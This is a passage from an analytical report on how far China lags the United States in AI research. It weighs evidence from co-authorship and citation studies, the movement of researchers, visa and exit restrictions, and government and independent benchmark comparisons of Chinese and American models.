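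The z-scores need careful interpretation because, under the formula that Gallo and colleagues give for their random networks, the number of papers between two very active countries varies by about as much as its average. If Americans and Chinese wrote nothing together, the score would be only about −1. A falling score means that the shortfall has grown relative to the expected number of papers, but the main model cannot show that the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. The same formula implies that two very active countries need about three times the expected number of papers for a significant tie. Large countries can hardly reach that number with one another, which may be why Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not among themselves. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two methods that allow less random variation, and the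 United States and China drifted apart in both.

They conclude that the two countries are holding back from working together. If so, this began long before the present hostility, since the scores were already falling in the 2000s. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which investigated researchers with Chinese ties, dates from 2018. Rivalry between the governments may have added to the decline but cannot have started it. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) found that the subjects of Chinese papers had moved closer to those of American papers, and it found no sign of that rivalry in what researchers wrote about.

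Later data suggest a real decline in at least one field, machine learning, where international work made up a smaller proportion of papers in 2024 than in 2020. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links this to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also quotes an earlier AI Index, in which the number of American-Chinese AI papers quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic had closed borders by then, so politics is not the only possible cause. Collaboration between the two countries has not ended. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found authors from both countries on 141 of 5,290 papers (about 3%) at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference.

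### One centre or two

Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the 30 countries with the most AI papers moved relative to the United States and China between 2000 and 2021.

| Change in co-authorship and citations | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
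| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

These shifts describe how ties have changed, not how strong they are now. India, for example, has moved away from the United States but still has a significant tie with it.

Gallo and colleagues emphasise the countries that have moved closer to both the United States and China, because these countries could carry knowledge between two research communities that are drifting apart. But whether any country has moved closer to both depends on the method. When they shuffled the networks by swapping links one pair at a time, no country had. France, Israel and the Netherlands moved towards only one of the two, and Canada, Italy and Japan towards neither. They trust this method less, because nobody knows how many swaps are enough. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States under every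 method, and India, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China.

The results fit a world with two centres of research better than one with a single winner. They do not show that either centre can keep its published findings from the other, and a researcher in Shanghai can read a paper from California without knowing anyone there.

### Whether joint work is better

Papers that Americans and Chinese write together get more citations than other papers, but joint teams are also larger, and the Chinese laboratories in them are more often among the world's leading ones. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and a last author at the same institution, but no co-author from the other country. They counted citations in the first two years. The tables from their earlier version give these averages:

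| Year | US-led, with Chinese co-authors | US-led, without | Difference | China-led, with American co-authors | China-led, without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.3 | 6.5 | −18% | 3.8 | 2.0 | +92% |
| 2011 | 6.1 | 6.2 | −3% | 5.7 | 2.6 | +121% |
| 2014 | 8.0 | 6.8 | +18% | 6.7 | 3.7 | +81% |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 10.4 | +57% | 11.4 | 7.9 | +45% |

For US-led papers, the differences up to 2014 could be chance, but from 2015 they are clear. For China-led papers, the advantage was there from the start, but it shrank by more than half between 2011 and 2018. Among papers without foreign co-authors, the Chinese ones got less than a third as many citations as the American ones in 2005, and about three quarters as many in 2018. This comparison is rough, because each group was chosen to match a different set of joint papers, but it suggests that Chinese laboratories came to depend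 much less on American partners.

The matching does not show whether working together improves research or good researchers are more likely to work together. The journal version of the study, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), partly addresses this. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author, usually the laboratory head, with and without partners in the other country. The joint papers still did better, especially in recent years, so the laboratory head's talent does not explain the whole difference. But laboratory heads may well bring in foreign partners for their most promising projects, and matching on team size or institution cannot correct for that.

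Joint papers may also be cited more because they have readers in two countries. When AlShebli and colleagues left out citations from the lead author's own country, the advantage remained, but a US-led paper with a Chinese co-author could still collect extra citations from the co-author's colleagues in China. Their evidence from five leading AI conferences is better on this point because reviewers there do not see the authors' names. Joint papers made up a larger share of what each country published at these conferences. Connections are therefore less likely to explain the advantage, though this evidence cannot show that collaboration made the papers better.

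Choice of subject seems to be part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared AI papers' odds of being among the 5% most cited of their year. International papers had 47% higher odds after adjusting for number of authors, year, subfield and company involvement. The figure fell to 24% when the researchers also adjusted for how well a paper's subject matched its countries' existing strengths. About half of the apparent benefit of international work was therefore associated with what the teams worked on. The same may be true of American-Chinese papers, though the researchers did not test these separately.

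*The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research* (Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller) found that international collaborations produced more influential work everywhere, but that such collaboration had stagnated. AlShebli and colleagues found that American researchers' most-cited collaborations were those with China, while Chinese researchers' collaborations with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada were cited more than those with the United States. They suggest that the United States might lose more than China from a separation between the two. They call that analysis exploratory, and it assumes that the extra citations come from the collaboration.

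### Researchers who move

People who move between the United States and China write many of the two countries' joint papers. Each country receives more AI scientists from the other than from anywhere else. AlShebli and colleagues matched these movers with scientists who had not moved but had similar career lengths, numbers of papers and citations. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for their matches who had not moved. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States had Chinese co-authors on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for their matches.

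People who have worked in a country can be expected to know more researchers there, so the change in co-authorship over time is more informative. Among researchers who moved to China, the share of papers with American co-authors fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share with Chinese co-authors rose from 45% to 51%. A researcher's move can therefore connect two countries for a decade or more.

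The study counts a move only if the researcher had already published. This excludes students who left China for an American doctorate before publishing anything, so the figures miss a large part of how careers connect the countries.

### What a country takes up next

Zhou and colleagues found that countries usually move into AI topics close to ones they already know, which suggests that reading papers isn't enough to take up a new one. They sorted 494,311 papers from leading AI conferences and journals into 150 topics, and treated two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both. They counted a country as specialised in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of the country's AI papers than of the world's, for example if image processing accounted for 8% of the country's AI papers and 5% of the world's.

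They then compared the 1990s, the 2000s and the years 2010 to 2021. The more closely a topic was related to a country's existing specialities, the more likely the country was to specialise in it in the next decade. A paper whose subject fitted the country's existing expertise well (0.6 on Zhou and colleagues' scale) was also four times as likely to be among the most cited as one whose subject fitted poorly (0.1).

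This pattern resembles the logistic version of the technology-gap model, in which a follower's ability to absorb technology is limited. A country with few specialists can read the same papers as everyone else and still be unable to use them. But the pattern is a poor guide to the contest between the two leaders. Over the whole period, the United States specialised in language and robotics, and China in computer vision and older statistical methods. China's companies have since built some of the world's best language models. Specialisation is a matter of proportions, so a country with as many researchers as China can have a great many working on language without specialising in it. Zhou and colleagues also measured change by the decade, so a lag of six months would look the same as one of three years in their results.

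Whether China's growth came from its own research (f in the model) or from learning abroad (k) is harder to establish. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) concludes that learning from abroad was secondary, because more than 70% of China's AI papers had only Chinese authors and under 12% were joint work with Americans. But a team with no foreign members can build entirely on foreign papers, so these figures don't support that conclusion. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* finds that earlier changes in the American share of publications help predict later changes in China's. That would fit China learning from American research, but one series can help predict another without causing it.

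### What papers leave out

The three largest of these studies stop just before the present competition. Gallo and colleagues' co-authorship data end in 2021, as do the data used by AlShebli and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AlShebli and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may have changed the field dramatically.

Citations are also a poor record of use. Researchers cite papers they have barely read, and an engineer who builds a published method into a commercial model need not cite anyone. If a Chinese company uses a technique from an American paper and publishes nothing about it, the citation data will show no connection. Methods could therefore be copied quickly between the two countries even if their researchers cite each other less than expected.

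The most serious gap is that the companies at the frontier keep much of their work to themselves. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. This doesn't show that companies publish fewer papers, because a company can publish as many as before and still leave out the methods behind its best model. But followers have a lot to lose if companies hold back. In Zhou and colleagues' data, which predate most of this secrecy, a company co-author raised a paper's odds of being among the most cited by 34%.

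Secrecy can also distort the national shares. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* suggests that Western papers may have lost ground in citations because influential Western researchers moved from universities to private companies, a plausible but untested explanation. If these researchers now publish less, the American share of top papers will fall even without a slowdown in American research, and China's 41 papers in the top 100 will overstate its position at the frontier. Countries behind the frontier also learn less from papers than they used to. How much this slows them depends on what they can learn by hiring people, studying finished models or running their own experiments.

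## Evidence from where AI researchers train and work

A company can leave a method out of its papers, but the people who developed it still know it when they take a job elsewhere. In the technology-gap model, a researcher who brings knowledge from the leading country to a follower raises k, the rate at which the follower learns from the leader. A researcher who stays in the follower country and makes discoveries there adds to f, the follower's own research.

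China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. But nearly half of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Several studies therefore look at the smaller group of researchers who publish at the NeurIPS conference, which accepts roughly a quarter of submissions.

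### Three samples of NeurIPS authors

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, introduced the standard method in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). Its staff drew a random sample of papers from the 2019 conference and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. They recorded where each person took a first degree, studied for their highest graduate degree (finished or not) and worked at the time, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. They repeated this for 2022, and The Economist applied the method to the December 2025 conference.

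The country where a researcher earned their first degree is a rough substitute for nationality. Someone who grew up in Shanghai but went to college in Michigan counts as American. Counting by doctorate instead would credit the United States with many more researchers, since non-citizens earn nearly half of American doctorates in AI-related subjects, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

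| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | MacroPolo | MacroPolo | The Economist |
| Papers in the sample | 175 | 186 | 600 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Work for a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work for an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
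| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share now in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |

The American figure of 18% for 2022 comes from *Beyond Ethics* (2025), a paper on medical AI. The last row's figures for 2022 and 2025 come from The Economist.

MacroPolo reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its samples, and the same formula gives about 4 points for the 2025 sample. Margins are wider for smaller groups, such as Chinese graduates. The rise from 47% to 50% in the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees could be chance, but the shift in where researchers work between 2019 and 2025 is far too large to be.

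MacroPolo found 34% of Chinese graduates in China in 2019, while *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) put 37% at Chinese institutions using the same data. The two teams may have classified people differently. For example, a researcher in Tencent's American office could be counted under the United States, where the office is, or under China, where the company has its headquarters.

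A separate count by Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) supports the overall picture. They examined every paper accepted for 2024 and 2025 instead of a sample, and found that China had become the largest contributor. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation in 2025, followed by Google, according to the business site KrASIA.

The number of author places at NeurIPS filled from American institutions more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, even though the American share fell by almost half, so the falling share doesn't mean that researchers have been leaving America. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, and the average paper in the samples went from about four authors to nearly seven. Combined with the shares, these figures give roughly 3,200 American places in 2019 and 11,000 in 2025, counting a person once for each paper. Chinese institutions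 went from about 600 places to 13,000. "Top AI researchers", the usual name for NeurIPS authors, therefore covers many more people than in 2019, and being one is less of a distinction than it was.

Up to 2022, China gained both because it trained a larger share of the authors and because more of those it trained worked at home. People with Chinese first degrees rose from 29% to 47% of all authors, and the proportion of them working in China rose from 34% to 58%. After 2022 their share of all authors hardly grew, but the proportion working in China rose further, to 68%. The Economist projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028 if the trend continues. A straight line through the 2022 and 2025 figures gives the same ratio, but it will be too high if the share of Chinese graduates has levelled off and most of those who want to stay already do.

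NeurIPS authors may also be a poor sample of the people who build frontier models. Chinese scientists often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion, The Economist notes, while many of America's best researchers work for companies that publish little. It therefore also looked at staff lists. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list for Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of its researchers as being from China. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from America. American AI research thus depends heavily on people who grew up in China.

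MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) looked separately at the very best papers, the roughly 2% of submissions that the conference chose for a talk. In 2022, the United States was still by far the leading place of work for their authors.

### Who stayed, and who never came

In December 2025, Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the original tracker, and Sophie Zhuang, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, revisited the 2019 sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries.

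Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Those six years included the pandemic, a trade war and a series of investigations of Chinese scientists, so the number who stayed is good evidence against a mass departure. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share going to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, but even 18% over six years would not be a mass departure.

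Retention could be this high even if arrivals had fallen sharply, because the cohort includes only people who had already come. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 2% of them leave each year. After six years, about 89% of the original group are still there, whether 100 newcomers arrive each year or only 10. With only 10, however, the total number of Chinese researchers in the country shrinks.

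In 2019, 56% of the Chinese graduates in the NeurIPS sample were at American institutions. In 2025, 68% were in China, so at most 32% were at American institutions. Since most of the older group stayed in America, much of the change must come from newer researchers who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion, though they call their data on arrivals limited.

More of those who studied abroad are also going home. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019, and 28% by 2025. This group includes people who studied in countries other than the United States, and recent graduates, who have fewer reasons to stay than a tenured professor. Part of the rise could also come from researchers abroad joining companies that do not let them publish, which removes them from the sample. Suppose 12 of 100 people who study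 abroad go home. If half of the 88 who stay join such companies, a sample of authors will contain 12 returnees and 44 who stayed. The share of returnees will then be 21%, even though no one else has gone home.

A much larger study suggests that departures from America are not new. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked American science and engineering doctorates from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later papers. Of the graduates who kept publishing, about 10% had left the country within five years and 25% within fifteen. For AI, the fifteen-year figure was between 20% and 30%. Overall leave rates have been stable for decades. About half of the most recent leavers went to Asia, and 40% of those who went to East and South Asia chose China, or roughly one in five of all recent leavers. The fifteen-year rate cannot yet reflect recent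 politics, because the graduates of 2009 are the last who could be tracked for fifteen years by 2024.

### What one returnee can do

One of Carnegie's ten returnees was Yang Zhilin. He earned his first degree from Tsinghua in 2015 and then a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world for a time in July 2026. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open models.

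Yang is one of the hundred people in the count. Others among the ten who left also took influential positions: another founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. A retention rate gives each of them the same weight as a doctoral student who stayed in the United States. If a country that is behind needs only a few people who know how to train a large model, the 10% of a cohort who leave may bring it most of what the cohort knows.

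Yang's case doesn't prove that this is how China caught up. Nobody knows whether he could have built Moonshot without his years in Pittsburgh, or whether someone else would have built a similar company. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree. If a few individuals matter so much, the work of several of the 87 who stayed may matter as much to American companies as Yang's does to Moonshot.

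Patents give a rough measure of what a country loses when a scientist leaves. Shvadron and colleagues counted which countries' patents cited papers by scientists who left the United States. American patent owners made 70% of the citations to papers the scientists wrote before leaving and 50% of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The share from the scientist's new country rose from 2% to 10%. Moving makes a scientist's work more useful to the destination, but American inventors still use it more than anyone else. These figures are averages across all sciences and many destinations. Also, an inventor in California can build on a published paper far more easily than on an unpublished method at Moonshot.

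### The 89% figure

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Newspapers reported this as a collapse in arrivals.

The chapter behind the 89% claim reports *net flow*, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave, which differs from what the claim describes. Stanford HAI (2026) sets the claim beside the chart of net flow in its own summary. Net flow can fall sharply even when neither arrivals nor departures change much. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 764 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals then fall by 5% to 950 and departures rise to 924, the net gain falls by 89% to 26.

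Data from the company Zeki show that the net flow of AI talent into the United States fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are rolling twelve-month averages, apparently of monthly numbers, which would make the net gain for 2025 about 310 people. That is close to break-even for a country with 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* also describes Zeki's findings as close to break-even. Zeki identifies talent outside China, so its figures are a poor guide to how many researchers China keeps or gains.

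*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, used a different method and reached a gloomier conclusion. It traced training and employment in 36 countries through the affiliations of people who had published at fifteen top AI venues. Until 2016 about 30% of these researchers had trained in the United States, and since 2020 fewer than 20% have. Among the 36 countries, the number training at home increased only in China.

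China's growth alone would reduce American universities' share, even if they trained as many people as before. But NSDPI also found that the United States has retained fewer of its researchers since 2009, which is hard to reconcile with Shvadron and colleagues' finding that the rate of leaving was stable. One study followed researchers drawn from AI venues, and the other followed people with American doctorates in all the sciences. Both can lose track of people who stop publishing, including those who join a secretive American company. For Chinese researchers already in America, Carnegie's small cohort is better evidence, because Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each person worked.

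### India, Britain and Europe

India has the second-largest group of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, 50,460 people. It also had the largest net loss of such people in 2025, though its loss was much larger in earlier years. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes a description of the country as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". In MacroPolo's samples of NeurIPS authors, the share of Indians working in India also rose, from almost none in 2019 to a fifth in 2022. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025), which covers all the sciences, reports that only 26.6% of those who had moved abroad came back.

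This resembles China's path at an earlier stage, though India has so far produced no equivalent of DeepSeek. It also suggests that part of America's slowdown is unrelated to China. Across all countries, the share of NeurIPS authors working outside the country of their first degree fell from 53% in 2019 to 42% in 2022.

In Zeki's data, Britain had a small net gain in 2025, second only to America's, and Germany had a small net loss. MacroPolo found that Britain, South Korea and continental Europe had become slightly more popular places to work by 2022. But NSDPI found that Saudi Arabia and South Korea were the only American allies not losing more AI researchers than they gained. Zeki and NSDPI disagree even on the direction of the net flows for Britain and South Korea, probably because the flows are so small. Germany's 2025 loss, for example, would come to about 30 people a year out of 48,520.

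Europe is held back more by its small number of AI researchers than by emigration. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that Britain has only a small share of the world's AI researchers, and that no British university is among the ten where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degrees. Nine of those ten are Chinese.

Researchers who avoid the United States may not go to Europe instead. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026), which covers highly skilled workers of all kinds, finds that international moves slowed most in Canada, Britain and Europe between 2024 and 2025, while the United States extended its lead as a destination.

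### Visas and exit permits

The United States began tightening restrictions on Chinese researchers in 2018. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether, visa renewals took so long that students could not be sure of finishing their degrees, and prosecutors indicted researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. *Beyond Ethics* also lists travel bans, revoked visas and cancelled grants as likely deterrents.

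In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for employers seeking new H-1B visas, the usual work permit for foreign engineers. Google can afford that for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up often can't. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* predicts that the fee will change the economics of start-ups, though a court or a later government might remove the fee.

In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that if the United States expelled every researcher of Chinese origin and all of them returned to China, America would lose 29% of its top AI researchers and China would more than double its number. Applying those changes to the 2019 shares gives the United States 42% of the world's top AI researchers and China 28%. MacroPolo found the same shares in 2022, without any such expulsion, because the number of researchers working at home in China had grown.

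China restricts AI talent from traveling abroad. In 2025, its authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Such rules had long applied to state companies, nuclear scientists and some professors, but not to private firms. In September, the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

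Chinese officials' worries grew after Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. The Chinese government evidently believes its researchers now know things worth taking to America. The rules could backfire, because an ambitious engineer who expects to need a permit later has a reason to emigrate early.

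American visa rules and Chinese exit rules tend to keep Chinese researchers in China. This raises f, because more of them do their research there, and lowers k, because fewer learn how American laboratories work or keep in touch with former colleagues. The lag could therefore lengthen or shorten. In the earlier example, with g = 2, f = 1 and k = 2, the lag settles at 3 months. It stays at 3 months if f rises to 1.2 and k falls to 1.6. If America cannot replace the people who no longer come, its own growth rate, g, will fall.

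### Is talent shifting to China?

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* presents DeepSeek and Manus as evidence that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. The Economist thinks the numbers increasingly favour China, and gives reasons that will probably last. Chinese universities have improved. The Qiming Plan, a recruitment scheme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Researchers who recently returned to China told the newspaper they liked the job market and being near their families.

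Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied to this sort of argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk. She considers famous returnees such as Yang, or Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, selective examples, and points instead to Carnegie's 87 out of 100. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and a shortage of computing power leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. She concludes that talent still flows one way, from China to America.

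Pay and computing power are good reasons to expect most Chinese researchers in San Francisco to stay, but they matter less for a graduate in Beijing who has no American visa or job offer. Calling researchers' movement "one way" also overstates it, because ten people in Carnegie's cohort left for China and returnees make up a growing share of NeurIPS authors.

The headcount comparison can support either side. DeepSeek's small staff limits how many ideas it can test. But if a company with a twentieth of Anthropic's employees can stay within months of the frontier, a follower may need far fewer researchers than the leader. One possible explanation is that much of DeepSeek's progress came from learning what others had already discovered.

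Qian mainly asks whether China would overtake the United States if American companies deliberately slowed down for a while, a policy known as *pacing*. Her answer that talent matters little is convincing for that question, because a student who chooses Tsinghua over Stanford this autumn will need years to become a senior researcher. The Economist's figures are more relevant to who will be doing the research in the 2030s, by which time many of today's Chinese students will have finished their doctorates without ever working in the United States.

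## Tests of how far other countries' models lag

Tests of finished models measure what a country's researchers have built, not just what their papers and careers suggest they might be able to build. If a Chinese and an American model are given the same test, the Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached its score. In the technology-gap model, this lag depends on both the follower's own research and its copying, and test scores don't show how much each contributes.

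Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many *benchmarks* (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US and British governments run their own tests. The US Department of Commerce tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model, from a Beijing company, was similar to an American model from six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag on cyber tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

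Most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. The best open models since early 2025 have mostly been Chinese, so this is a fair substitute for comparing countries, though Chinese companies also sell closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracks the lag in days. Mozilla estimated it from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 for cyber tasks only.

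| Published | Source | What it compares | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since 2023 | ECI | 3 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 16 benchmarks, some unpublished | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over every day | 4 months (6 by a stricter test) |
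| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 15 benchmarks | 6 months (4 on cyber tasks) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber version of ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

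### How CAISI turns test results into one number

CAISI borrows its method from the design of exams for people. *Item response theory* takes a record of which students answered which questions correctly, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. In CAISI's version the students are AI models. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

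probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then expresses ability in points, so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving any given task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

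V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do at most five percentage points better. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, the two models' scores were within three percentage points of each other.

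The factor of 14 applies to individual tasks. The ratio is smaller across a whole benchmark, which includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can. On CAISI's cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 Pro about 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 5 times V4 Pro's.

V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability at everything. V4 Pro was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity, so the eight-month gap depends partly on CAISI's decision to give those fields equal weight.

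### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. They put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a public set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result, so it had no reason to think DeepSeek had misreported that score. The two organisations had mostly chosen different tests. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 contains evidence for both answers:

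| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
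| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |

V4 Pro keeps up on the first four tests and falls well behind on the last three, none of which DeepSeek had reported. The puzzles and PortBench are not public, so a developer cannot easily train a model to do well on them. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. But the hacking challenges are public, and V4 Pro did badly on them too. It may be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

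CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. A different set chosen in advance might still have given a different lag. Epoch's separate index supports CAISI's answer. It gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, and the first American model to reach that level was also GPT-5.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from scores on Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

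That percentage means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A difference of 39 points gives the higher-rated model an expected 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56%. Adding 1,000 to every score would make the gap 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4%, but in both cases users would still prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

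*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Arena's weekly scores for 16 to 22 November. The best American model scored 1,527 and the best Chinese one 1,488, again a gap of 39 points. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, still scored 1,503, clearly more than any Chinese model. The 39-point gap, though small, therefore amounted to a lag of more than nine months.

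This result is better evidence about Arena than about China. Opus 4.6 had the same score as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, so the votes barely reflected nine months of progress. The older model probably already answered most of the voters' questions well. Arena is a reasonable guide to what people like in a chat assistant but a poor guide to what the most advanced models can do.

### An 8-point gap and a four-month lag

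Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models were four months behind closed ones, a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's later scores show that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, longer than the four Epoch reported.

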